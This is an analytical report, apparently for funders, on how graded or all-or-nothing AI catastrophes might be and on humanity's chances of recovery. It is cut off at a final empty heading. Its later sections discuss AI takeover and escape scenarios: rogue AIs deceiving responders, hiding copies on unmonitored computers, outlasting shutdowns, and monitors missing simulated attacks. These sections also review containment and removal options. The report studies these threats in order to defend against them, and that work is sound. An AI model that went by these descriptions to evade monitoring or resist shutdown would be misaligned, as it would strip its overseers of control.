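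Severity could be graded or all-or-nothing even if an AI system's behaviour changes suddenly. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models a system that stays safe until some quantity, such as its computing power or the strength of an attack on its safeguards, passes a critical value. The loss is zero below that value. Above it, in the standard case, the system jumps to a new state, and the loss depends on how far the quantity has overshot. If large overshoots become rarer according to a power law, so do large losses, and severity is graded even though the system is either safe or unsafe. But Perrier also considers a version in which the loss grows without limit at the critical value, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture. The model contains no data on AI, so it shows that both shapes are possible but not which is more likely.

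### Data that could reveal a lump

To tell whether the risk is concentrated at extinction, forecasters would have to estimate the probability of reaching each of several levels of harm between the death of a tenth of humanity and extinction. The probability would keep falling from each level to the next if severity is graded. If the risk is concentrated at extinction, the probability would level off well before the last level, because nearly every disaster that reached that point would kill everyone.

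*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of a small, informal survey at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks. The median estimates for superintelligent AI were 10 per cent for killing at least 1 million people by 2100, 5 per cent for at least 1 billion, and 5 per cent for extinction. For weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, they were 25, 10 and 5 per cent. The nanotechnology estimates halve between a billion deaths and extinction, but the AI estimates stay the same, as we would expect if AI catastrophes on that scale were all-or-nothing. The evidence is old and rough, though. People at such a conference may worry more than most, and they tend to answer in round numbers. The question was also limited to superintelligent AI, which excludes most of the misuse and accidents that would cause intermediate levels of harm.

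More recent surveys are less suitable for judging this. The experts that Saeri and colleagues consulted put substantial probability on both middling and catastrophic harm, but the top category is open-ended, so their answers don't show how probability is distributed above 1 million deaths. The questions in *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* have different deadlines, which makes their forecasts hard to compare. It reports a 44 per cent chance of an AI disaster doing $1 trillion of damage before 2070. This is higher than the chance forecasters gave a disaster with $100 billion of damage or 1 million deaths, because that question had an earlier deadline.

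A better survey would ask the same people about the same thresholds, with the same deadline, and ask separately about misuse, accidents and misaligned AI. It would publish each person's answers as well as the medians, because if the panel were split between people who expect only graded disasters and people who expect only extinction, the medians might not match anyone's view.

### Planning for a mixture

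Pandemics, cyberattacks, wars and cascades of failures probably vary in severity by degrees, with a small chance of extinction. Each can stop at many points, and RAND's results suggest that none would kill everyone without sustained effort. This holds even if AI makes such disasters much more common. A takeover by an AI with a decisive advantage is closer to all-or-nothing, at least in whether humans keep control. A failed takeover falls in the middle, and how often one would happen depends mainly on whether AI systems act before they can win. The invented example shows how much their timing could depend on how soon they expect to be replaced.

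The overall distribution is therefore most likely a mixture, and the tournament's ratios give a rough idea of its proportions. Assume that AI takeover attempts that kill a tenth of humanity go on to extinction 80 per cent of the time, and that other AI disasters of that size do so 2 per cent of the time, in line with the nuclear ratio. If w is the share of catastrophes that are takeover attempts, then

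0.8w + 0.02(1 − w) = 0.25

for the experts, which makes w about 30 per cent. The superforecasters' ratio makes it about 20 per cent. Even if AI is exceptionally lethal on average, most AI catastrophes of this size could be of the graded kind. Some of the survivors might live under permanent AI control, however, so the share that leaves survivors is an upper limit on the share that is recoverable.

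A funder should estimate the two parts separately. For graded disasters, a value of a can be used to divide Samotsvety's 10 per cent per decade among bands of severity. With a = 0.6, the chance is 7.5 per cent for 1 to 10 million deaths, 1.9 per cent for 10 to 100 million, 0.45 per cent for 100 to 800 million and 0.2 per cent above that. With a = 1, the chances are 9, 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 per cent. The choice of a also determines how expected deaths are spread across the bands. Each full tenfold band contributes 10^(1−a) times as many as the one below it, which is 2.5 times as many with a = 0.6 and the same number with a = 1. A funder who doesn't know a should check whether the same policy is preferred under both values.

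Counting smaller disasters is a poor way to judge whether takeovers are all-or-nothing. Ten AI-assisted cyberattacks that each killed thousands of people would be good evidence about the next cyberattack but weak evidence about whether a patient, misaligned AI exists. A decade without large AI disasters would not rule one out either, since a quiet decade is also what the all-or-nothing argument predicts. Repeated attempts by misaligned AIs to seize resources at poor odds would be evidence against that argument and a reason to move probability from extinction to disasters of intermediate severity.

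## Judging recovery when the cause of the disaster has passed

After a pandemic burns out or a war ends in a ceasefire, recovery depends on what the survivors still have and know, because no adversary, such as a hostile AI, is still working against them. "Recovery" can mean that enough people survive to continue the species, that industry and technology return to their former level, or that people regain their political freedom. Writers often quote a high probability for one of these as if it covered all three.

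An estimate of the chance of recovery also has to state its starting point. Sienicki and Sienicki define civilisational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain today's global civilisation, and ask analysts to say when a figure assumes that collapse has already occurred. Many disasters would not cause a collapse, so the chance of recovering from a pandemic is higher than the chance of recovering from a collapse that a pandemic caused.

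### Three historical shocks

The death tolls and population shares in this table are the ones Beckstead gives.

| Shock | Deaths | Share of world population | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1350 | 75–200 million | 17–45 per cent (30–60 per cent of Europe's) | Europe's population took roughly two centuries to regain its earlier level |
| 1918 influenza | 50–100 million | 3–5 per cent | World population probably never fell from one year to the next |
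| Second World War | 40–85 million | 2–4 per cent | Output passed its pre-war level by about 1950 in most of western Europe and by the mid-1950s in Japan; the Soviet population regained its pre-war level in the mid-1950s |

Even Hiroshima had 357,000 inhabitants by 1955, more than any common estimate of its population before the atomic bomb. But Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and western Europe received American food, money and machinery after the war. A disaster that hit every country at once would leave no outside source of help.

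Only the Black Death killed a share of humanity comparable to the worst disasters considered here, and most of its survivors were farmers who knew how to feed themselves. Most people in rich countries today depend on lorries, electricity and factory-made fertiliser. Beckstead adds that the plague came before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so it can't show whether a shock of that size would interrupt such progress. Modern survivors would have the advantage of knowing about germs, though.

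Evidence from the more distant past is mixed too. Radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites suggest that populations over the past 30,000 years declined regularly and usually took 100 to 500 years to recover. Populations that had been through more declines recovered faster, which is not encouraging for a civilisation that has almost never had to recover from one.

### Would enough people survive?

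Few people have studied this question closely. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that Rodriguez, a researcher, may have spent more time on it than anyone else. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, she assumes that nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power and government, fail for more than six months. Her mildest case is a pandemic that kills half of humanity but damages no infrastructure. She doubts it would cause a worldwide collapse, but if it did, she expects roughly the following events.

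1. Shops and food stocks could feed the 4 billion survivors for between several months and a year.
2. People would fight over the supplies until few enough remained for the supplies to support, perhaps 10 to 100 million.
3. Those people would have a "grace period" of a year to a decade or more in which to learn to farm, fish and hunt.
4. Many would need no lessons. The world has 1 to 2 billion subsistence farmers, and if half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could carry on, at least 50 million would remain.

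In the same analysis, Rodriguez also allows for hundreds of millions of long-term survivors, or even a few billion. The number depends largely on how they get their food. She cites estimates that the Earth could support about 10 million hunter-gatherers but perhaps 3 billion subsistence farmers. This difference hardly affects the risk of extinction, but it could mean billions more deaths.

The Franklin expedition is a warning about step 3. More than a hundred of its men died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the local Inuit, who lived well there. Rodriguez replies that survivors of a modern collapse would have lighters, knives and books. She searched a popular survival handbook for the information that several lost expeditions had lacked and found almost all of it. But survivors who had only read about these skills would have to learn to use them while hungry.

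Rodriguez's most severe case leaves 800,000 people alive, about as many as the pathogen in RAND's study would. She thinks 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes, may be enough to repopulate the Earth, so the danger is that survivors might be scattered in groups too small to last. If they lived in evenly spread groups of ten, each group would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

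A simple calculation supports her optimism. If n groups each have a probability r of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

r^n.

Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance of extinction is then 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it rises to 45 per cent. But Rodriguez finds it implausible that groups that large would die out so often.

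As Rodriguez acknowledges, the calculation depends heavily on each group's survival being independent of the others'. Adding a 2 per cent chance of a shared disaster that kills every group, such as a change in climate that ruins harvests everywhere, raises the risk in the first example from 0.03 per cent to about 2 per cent. Estimates of extinction after a collapse should therefore focus on what could strike all survivors at once. Rodriguez calls her work a first step and reports spending only an hour or two on whether survivors would destroy one another in the fighting after a pandemic.

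### Would industry return?

Rodriguez's draft on technological stagnation, written in 2019 and 2020, starts from a world where people have gone back to hunting and gathering. She expects farming to return quickly if the climate is suitable, because people in several regions invented it independently after the last ice age. Industrialisation is harder to judge, since it began only once. For her main estimate, she assumes that if history ran again, industrialisation would come an average of 10,000 years after farming. She then estimates how much faster or slower people living among the remains of an industrial society would get there.

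| Factor | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, less depleted resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

The low figures multiply to about 3 and the high ones to 90, so dividing 10,000 years by these products gives a range of about 100 to 3,700 years. A more pessimistic starting assumption of 90,000 years gives 1,000 to 33,000 years.

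The fourth row, on surviving institutions, affects the estimate most, and Rodriguez calls her view of it "very speculative". If surviving institutions made no difference, the main range would become roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. She argues that institutions can outlast buildings, but if people went back to hunting and gathering, institutions would have to survive without the courts, schools and markets that sustain them now.

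Rodriguez converts these times into odds of recovery between 97 and 99.99 per cent by estimating the chance that a natural disaster would wipe out humanity before industry returned, using a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year. She assumes that industry would return given enough time, which is what a sceptic doubts. She published the draft more than two years after writing it, with a warning that parts were probably wrong. By then she considered permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

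The philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95 per cent, even after a disaster that kills 99.9 per cent of people and leaves 8 million. Haydn Belfield, who wrote an academic chapter on collapse and recovery, said he also concluded that unrecoverable collapse is unlikely, in a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video script based on MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill advised Rodriguez on her project and she drew heavily on conversations with Belfield, so a shared mistake could affect all three, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

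### Reasons for doubt

Historians disagree about why the Industrial Revolution happened. Beckstead spoke to David Christian, who thought that some very general features of industrialisation, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable for a species that can pass on so much knowledge. Joel Mokyr told him that industrialisation required an unusual scientific culture, and that no country would have developed computers or antibiotics without it. Song dynasty China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines, yet its growth stalled. Survivors would benefit from knowing that industry is possible, but if Mokyr is right, they would also need to preserve habits of experiment and argument, which people don't learn from machinery.

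The population might not grow back either. *Irrecoverable collapse* draws on essays by Geruso and Spears and by Alexandrie and Eden to argue that rapid population growth like that of the past few centuries is not automatic, and that technological progress depends on population. Growing from 8 million people to 8 billion would take about 700 years at 1 per cent a year, but over 17,000 years at 0.04 per cent, the average rate between 10,000 BC and 1700. The population would never reach 8 billion again if families had too few children to replace themselves.

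A lack of energy is a weaker objection to recovery, at least for a first collapse. Plenty of coal remains near the surface, although *Irrecoverable collapse* describes the easily accessible fossil fuels as used up. One American surface mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, double Britain's output in 1850. Charcoal could replace some coal where there are enough trees. Rodriguez is much less confident that resources would last through many collapses.

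Knowledge is vulnerable in a different way. If 99.9 per cent of people died at random, a skill known to a million people would still have about a thousand practitioners, but one known to 50 people would probably have none. Small populations also lose skills over time, because most pupils are slightly worse than their teachers and a small population has few who surpass them. Surviving examples of the work may not prevent the loss. People mostly lost the ability to build in concrete for many centuries, even though they could still study the Pantheon.

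Books are the main defence against losing knowledge. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Paper and microfilm can last for centuries in good conditions. Solid-state drives may start losing data after a few years without power. Hard drives hold data longer but have mechanical parts that fail. Even an intact drive is useless without a working computer and the right software. Much of the newest knowledge exists only in digital form, so it could disappear first.

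*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that collapse and recover. It describes recovery by the fraction of capacity that survives and the delay before rebuilding, and assumes people can improve both in advance. One method is a "recovery kit", a store of essential knowledge for survivors. But survivors might not know the kit exists or be able to understand it. Printing practical manuals in several languages, with diagrams, therefore seems a better first investment than storing more data in a medium that needs a laboratory to read.

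### A checklist applied to a pandemic

Suppose a virus designed with AI kills 30 per cent of humanity in two years and then stops spreading. About 5.6 billion people survive, roughly the world's population in 1994.

| Need | Question to ask | After this pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| People | Are there enough workers, in the right places? | Yes in total, but with severe local shortages |
| Food | Can farmers plant, and can food reach the cities, before stocks run out? | Fields and roads are intact; labour and transport are the weak points |
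| Energy | Can crews keep power stations and fuel supplies running? | Equipment is intact; crews have lost members |
| Knowledge | Do people with each essential skill survive, and can they teach? | Almost every skill survives somewhere |
| Institutions | Will people accept money, keep contracts and obey lawful orders? | The least certain item |

The needs depend on one another, so recovery can fail even when they are well met on average. If each member of a five-person control-room crew had an independent 70 per cent chance of surviving, only 17 per cent of crews would remain complete, although nearly every crew would have at least one survivor. In that case, cross-training and written procedures would help more than an extra generator.

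Survivors' absence from work could matter as much as the deaths themselves. One expert told Rodriguez that some resilience specialists expect the economy to collapse if 40 per cent of people have died or stopped working, though she found no written source for this. If 30 per cent had died, the world would reach that threshold when one survivor in seven stayed at home because of fear or illness, or to care for orphans. Most of the experts she spoke to still thought a worldwide failure of critical systems exceedingly unlikely, even if half of humanity died.

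Institutions affect all the other needs. For example, a farmer won't send grain to a city for money that may be worthless next month. *The people's history of collapse* reports Luke Kemp's view that inequality makes societies fragile and democratic participation makes them more resilient, which is a reason to consider politics as well as supplies.

For this pandemic, 99 per cent is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that today's technology returns or is never lost. The figure is a judgement, but MacAskill puts the chance at well over 95 per cent even for a disaster that leaves 1/700 as many survivors. The first harvests would be an early test of the estimate. It would be too high if food were rotting on farms while cities starved a year after the outbreak ended. Whether the population returned to 8 billion would be a poor test, because birth rates were falling anyway and 5.6 billion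 people ran an industrial civilisation in 1994.

### Regaining freedom and good values

Political recovery can take much longer than economic recovery, or go in another direction. After the Black Death, serfdom declined in much of western Europe as scarce workers bargained for better terms, but in later centuries landlords in much of eastern Europe tightened serfdom. After the Second World War, Poland rebuilt its factories within years, but its people waited more than four decades for free elections. An economist measuring only output would have dated Poland's recovery to about the same period as West Germany's.

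Beckstead worries that a catastrophe could weaken open societies relative to authoritarian ones, especially if it struck the open societies hardest. He notes that the spread of democracy, religious tolerance and women's equality is recent and poorly understood, so survivors might rebuild the technology without those values. A commenter on *Irrecoverable collapse* adds that a disaster could push the world towards totalitarianism without first causing a collapse. The essay's author finds it hard to see how a pandemic or nuclear war would produce a totalitarian world government rather than dictatorships in some countries. That is a fair reason to think permanent worldwide tyranny is much less likely than national tyranny. But a society that keeps its computers and police forces can still carry out surveillance, so a milder disaster may not be safer for freedom.

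A planner should therefore estimate political recovery separately. Suppose, for illustration, that technology has a 99 per cent chance of recovering from the pandemic, and that if it does, people have a 95 per cent chance of keeping or eventually regaining control over their governments. The chance of both is about 94 per cent, so the risk of permanent loss is about 6 per cent instead of 1, before counting any extra danger from later disasters. Most of that risk is political, so stored grain would do little to reduce it. Emergency laws that expire unless a parliament renews them would help more, and the first missed expiry date or cancelled election would be an early sign that the 95 per cent estimate was too high.

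## Judging recovery while the AI that caused the disaster is still active

The high odds of recovering from the pandemic in the previous section depended on the virus having stopped spreading. After a failed AI takeover, survivors might have to rebuild while some of the AI systems responsible were still running. An AI that is still active can respond to countermeasures, so a measure that works at first may soon fail. It can benefit from repairs, because the power stations and networks that hospitals need may also supply computers it controls. It can deceive the people responding to it into believing that their systems are clean. Unlike a virus that has run out of hosts, it can also return once governments lift emergency measures.

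An AI that merely malfunctions poses none of these problems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes an outage in December 2025, when an AI agent called Kiro mistakenly deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service. The outage lasted more than 13 hours, but nothing was working against the engineers repairing the damage.

### Epidemics, insurgencies and malware

Responders can end an epidemic without finding every case at once, because an outbreak shrinks as long as each case causes fewer than one new case on average. Health workers ended the natural spread of smallpox in 1977, and the virus still stored in two laboratories has not restarted it. But viruses change through chance mutation and selection, and they can't study a vaccination campaign or falsify a test result. People who recover from a virus are also often immune to it for years, whereas repairing one weakness in a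 computer protects it only against attacks that use that weakness.

Insurgents do plan, and they can wait for their opponents to leave. The Taliban lost power in 2001 and regained it in 2021 as American forces withdrew. An AI could rebuild faster than insurgents, who need years to raise and train new fighters, because it can copy itself as fast as it can get computers. But insurgents can usually count on sympathisers to feed and hide them, and an AI is less likely to have such support. Governments can also end an insurgency by bargaining, which is hard to do with an AI whose aims nobody knows.

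Self-spreading malware is physically the closest comparison, because it also consists of copies on computers. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of machines years later, even though Microsoft had released a patch before it appeared. The leftover copies did little harm, partly because defenders had blocked the internet addresses from which they could receive commands. But unlike ordinary malware, which a person has to update, an AI might revise its own methods. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) records a small example of AI activity resuming after a clean-up, in which the agents' message board came back after a wipe.

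### Costly or impossible, adversarial or accidental

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is the fullest public plan for such a disaster. It uses Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Extremely costly cases need a response plan. In impossible cases any response comes too late, so the only useful work is to prevent them or turn them into extremely costly ones beforehand. Impossible cases would not always kill everyone, but Gruetzemacher expects the loss of control to last indefinitely, so they are close to what this report calls existential. Extremely costly cases count as recoverable here only if people can also rebuild after regaining control.

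Gruetzemacher further divides the costly cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones, in which people lose control because they depend too heavily on AI or because many systems interact faster than anyone can supervise. Circuit breakers suit accidental cases. They act automatically and are easy to reset, like a pause in share trading or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. Adversarial cases call for escalation, in which officials deliberately authorise increasingly strong measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

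The severity of both adversarial and accidental cases depends on how deeply the AI is embedded in infrastructure. In adversarial cases, it also depends on the AI's capability. Responders have a short window to stop a capable AI that has just escaped and still depends on a few identifiable computers. Much weaker agents spread over millions of devices may be harder to remove. In accidental cases, severity also depends on how fast events unfold and how tightly the systems depend on one another.

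Responders may not know at first whether they face an accident or an attack, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't explain how to tell. If they mistake an accident for an attack, they may keep hospitals and banks offline for weeks without need, but resetting the circuit breaker during an attack may let the AI carry on. Until they know, they could restore essential services one at a time, which is slower than a reset but easier to reverse.

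### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes, according to how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Adversarial case | Accidental case | Likely harm from the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI against the rogue one | Automatic off switches, isolated test environments, human approval at set points | Disruption of at most one data centre |
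| 1 | Cutting off networks and computing power, with international coordination | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting of national networks | Severe economic damage and possible collapse of supply chains |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries, cutting of infrastructure links across borders | Loss of medical care, food and water, probably affecting billions of people |

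The step from class 0 to class 1 is likely to be abrupt, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread beyond two or three as well. Gruetzemacher proposes that officials move up a class only when the incident has done roughly as much damage as the stronger response would cause. That is sensible for an accident whose damage is visible. It could delay the response to an adversarial AI too long, because the damage so far may be small compared with what the AI is preparing to do. Officials would have to compare the damage from the response with the damage they expect from the AI.

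Within any class, containment comes first. It stops the AI from acting freely by denying it data centres, networks, robots, factories or power. The AI can survive containment, so neutralisation then removes it, or at least its ability to resume, so that the emergency measures can end. For an accident, this may only require switching off whatever let the systems coordinate. For an adversarial AI it may be much harder, and if officials lift containment too early, they will have to contain the AI again.

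Recovery can begin under containment, but it is slower and more painful than after neutralisation, and the harm from the emergency measures grows every week. Gruetzemacher writes that keeping the networks off for good or replacing the equipment would almost certainly neutralise an AI, but he doubts that any government would do this unless the damage was already close to existential. He also considers a recovery inadequate if it restores infrastructure but concentrates power.

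The framework leaves out detection, verification and international coordination, and a real response could fail at any of them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may not work if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They also found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Stix and colleagues add that without a shared definition of loss of control, people may miss early warnings, or raise so many false alarms that others stop listening.

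Companies have begun to set their own thresholds. According to *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026), OpenAI's staff must now pause an agent's activity after an alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that judgement with hindsight about a known attack. In a test by Anthropic, AI monitors had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. They missed 20 of the attacks every time and reliably caught only eight.

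### RAND's review of worldwide options

If an AI had already spread around the world, governments would need countermeasures with worldwide reach. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. He assumed an AI so dangerous that extreme collateral damage might be acceptable.

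One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Buildings, including large data centres, would shield much of the equipment inside them, and nobody could know the effect without trying it. The pulse could cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this may not be viable.

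Another option is to shut down the internet. Its designers built it to survive the loss of individual parts, so a shutdown would need many organisations in many countries to act together. Even then, a capable AI might still find ways to communicate. People would also lose services such as payments, traffic control, public safety and the control of some power and water systems. A successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and responders would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

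The last option is to use other AI tools against the rogue one. Vermeer considers programs that would spread and use up the computing power it needs, and a "hunter/killer AI" that would find and delete it. These would do less damage to infrastructure than the other options, and defenders could run them on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computers it could seize. But nobody has built such tools for this purpose, and tight restrictions might leave them too weak to win, while with looser ones people could lose control of them too. Gruetzemacher thinks they would be more useful for neutralisation than for containment, because they can't quickly cut off an AI's power or networks.

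Vermeer concludes that none of the existing options is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. He excluded local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, so his conclusion applies to an AI that has already spread worldwide. Gruetzemacher's framework isn't fully independent of Vermeer's paper, since Gruetzemacher reviewed the paper before publication and builds on it.

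Local measures also have problems. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied whether American officials could stop an AI by cutting off its electricity. They treat this as the last of six steps, after monitoring, voluntary disconnection from the network, shutdown by the developer, shutdown by the data centre's operator, and compulsory disconnection from the network. They found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly enough. Backup generators might also keep the computers on, as backup power did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection.

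If civilisation were threatened, officials might simply disregard the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues are more concerned with a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that investigators can identify, where officials would probably wait for a court. A quick response could keep such an incident small, so clearer legal powers would be most valuable for recoverable disasters. Cutting the power works only if the AI can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly distinguishes between an AI in a few easily located data centres and one that has spread widely to personal computers.

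### Removing a thousand copies

Suppose that an AI has 1,000 copies and that responders have a 99.9 per cent chance of removing each one. If the removals succeed or fail independently, the chance of removing them all is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37,

or about 37 per cent. There is also a 37 per cent chance that exactly one copy remains and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. To have a 99 per cent chance of removing all 1,000, responders would need to succeed with each copy about 99.999 per cent of the time.

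The result depends heavily on whether each copy's removal is independent of the others. If one removal tool worked either on every copy or on none, the chance of complete removal would be 99.9 per cent, but in the remaining 0.1 per cent of cases all 1,000 copies would survive. The average number left would be one, the same as with independent removals.

The calculation also assumes only one search. If a second search had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of removing each leftover copy, the chance of removing them all would rise from 37 to 99.9 per cent. But if the first search missed a copy because nobody checks that kind of device, the same search would miss it again. A second search is therefore more useful if a different team does it using different methods.

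Another assumption is that responders know how many copies there are. If there were really 1,010 and responders had no record of ten, they could remove every copy on their list and still leave ten. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that once developers have shared a dangerous model with even a limited group, it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied it further.

Finally, the copies may multiply between searches. If responders miss a share m of the copies in each search, and each surviving copy becomes g copies before the next search, the total shrinks only if

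m × g < 1.

This is the epidemic rule in another form. With m at 0.1 per cent, the total would still fall by nine tenths with each search, even if it grew a hundredfold between searches. With m at 10 per cent and twentyfold growth, it would double. An adaptive AI might also raise m by learning from each search, so the success rate of early searches is a poor guide to that of later ones.

A leftover copy isn't always a disaster. A file on a disconnected drive does nothing unless somebody runs it. A running copy may be harmless too, if it can't get more computing power or reach anything important, and if defenders have more capable systems watching for it. Removing the AI from data centres doesn't guarantee that any remaining copies are harmless. According to *The Closing Window*, a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely be small enough to run on a group of computers that nobody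 monitors. Responders should therefore estimate what a leftover copy could do, as well as the chance that one exists. A 63 per cent chance of at least one leftover copy is tolerable if each could only send spam, but not if one could rebuild the whole operation.

### Why people might still win

An AI needs electricity, chips and people to maintain them. This weakness limits the damage from a takeover attempt and also helps survivors afterwards. Replacing advanced chips, for example, takes factories with long chains of specialised suppliers. Vermeer's pessimistic review excludes this weakness by assuming an AI that can function without human maintainers, which no current AI could do. The weakness would matter less if companies automated mines, factories and power stations, so the chance of recovery may fall as the economy comes to rely on robots.

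Survivors might also have AI systems that still work for them. An AI hiding on scattered computers would have far less computing power than a government with several data centres, and defenders could use theirs to search for it and repair weaknesses. But if all the leading models were trained in similar ways, the others might share the rogue model's faults. It would be safer to keep some trusted systems that differ in design and are not connected to networks an attack might reach.

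Preparation could also make recovery possible, though extremely difficult, in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible. Gruetzemacher's examples are robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation, and power stations that people can shut down by hand whatever happens to the computers. Both are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a far more intelligent system can't get round. Scribner reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should similarly work only with a valid licence. Versions of this technology exist, but they would need to be much harder to bypass, and countries would have to agree to use them.

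The essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence would also help against an AI that obeyed a criminal, a rogue state or a company trying to seize power. Its author is less confident than RAND that people can build these defences, as the title indicates. Gruetzemacher calls such measures politically tractable and says work on them could start now. He also admits that they would take significant resources, that no exhaustive list of the necessary conditions exists, and that it is unclear which organisation could manage the work. Installing manual switches at power stations seems achievable, but securing every robot and advanced chip in the world would be much harder.

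Another kind of resilience makes emergency measures less deadly. Maharaj argues in *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety* that off switches probably won't be used without working human backups, because the economic cost would be too high. She also recommends drills, quarantine procedures and safe zones without AI.

An invented example shows how much backups could change the decision. Suppose that shutting down the power supply would kill 100 million people and have a 50 per cent chance of stopping an AI that would otherwise kill all 8 billion. Counting only people alive now, the shutdown saves lives on average if the chance that the AI is that dangerous exceeds

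100 million ÷ (0.5 × 8 billion) = 2.5 per cent.

If stored food, hand pumps and hospital generators reduced the deaths from the shutdown to 20 million, the figure would drop to 0.5 per cent. Leaders could then act on weaker evidence, and therefore earlier. Gruetzemacher adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI from attacking, though this would work less well on an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon. He considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He reports, however, that no state has acted on their work.

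### Exercises in which the shutdown came too late

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025 to see how the American government might respond to a rogue AI. The participants, who included researchers and current and former officials, played the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories.

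Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then, because the AI had spread so far. The week of uncertainty also made it harder to choose a response. If China was behind the attack, participants wanted to prepare for conflict with it, but if a rogue AI was, they needed China's help to secure networks. They couldn't easily do both. They could agree on steps that would help in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

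Participants also wanted ways to shut down particular systems instead of all of them, communications they could trust, and backups for finance, food and health care. They disagreed over what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

The exercise's designers decided in advance how far the AI had spread, and the exercise did not test whether the participants' responses would succeed. The results are therefore better evidence that the government was unprepared than that an AI could spread so far in a week. Vermeer co-wrote the report, so the report is not independent support for his review.

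In another exercise, held in Washington and based on the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the players did manage an international shutdown. By one participant's account, securing everything took a few months, and by then a highly intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players had also switched off the AI systems that might have helped them fight it, and they largely agreed that they had lost.

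This is a serious reply to anyone who expects a shutdown to settle the matter. But the players' defeat rested on their assumption that the hidden AI could rebuild its strength from a few computers. The argument from power, chips and labour implies that rebuilding would be slow and might expose the AI. Which view is right depends on how capable the AI would be with so little hardware, and neither exercise tested that.

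Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who claims an AI disaster would cause extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. A shutdown that came too late would explain only why the first intervention failed. People might still isolate the AI later or maintain functioning communities beyond its reach. Optimists likewise need to explain how responders would contain the AI, prevent its return, and then rebuild.

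Suppose responders have an 80 per cent chance of containing the AI, then a 70 per cent chance of neutralising it or keeping it contained without ruinous measures, and then a 95 per cent chance of rebuilding with their freedom intact. The chance of full recovery is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 53 per cent, compared with about 94 per cent in the earlier pandemic example. Nobody has measured any of these figures, but they show why a funder should not apply the odds of recovering from a pandemic to a failed takeover. The odds probably depend most on how far the AI has spread before people respond, so the estimate should be much higher for an AI confined to known data centres than for one already on millions of personal computers.

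### Signs of recovery and signs of a pause

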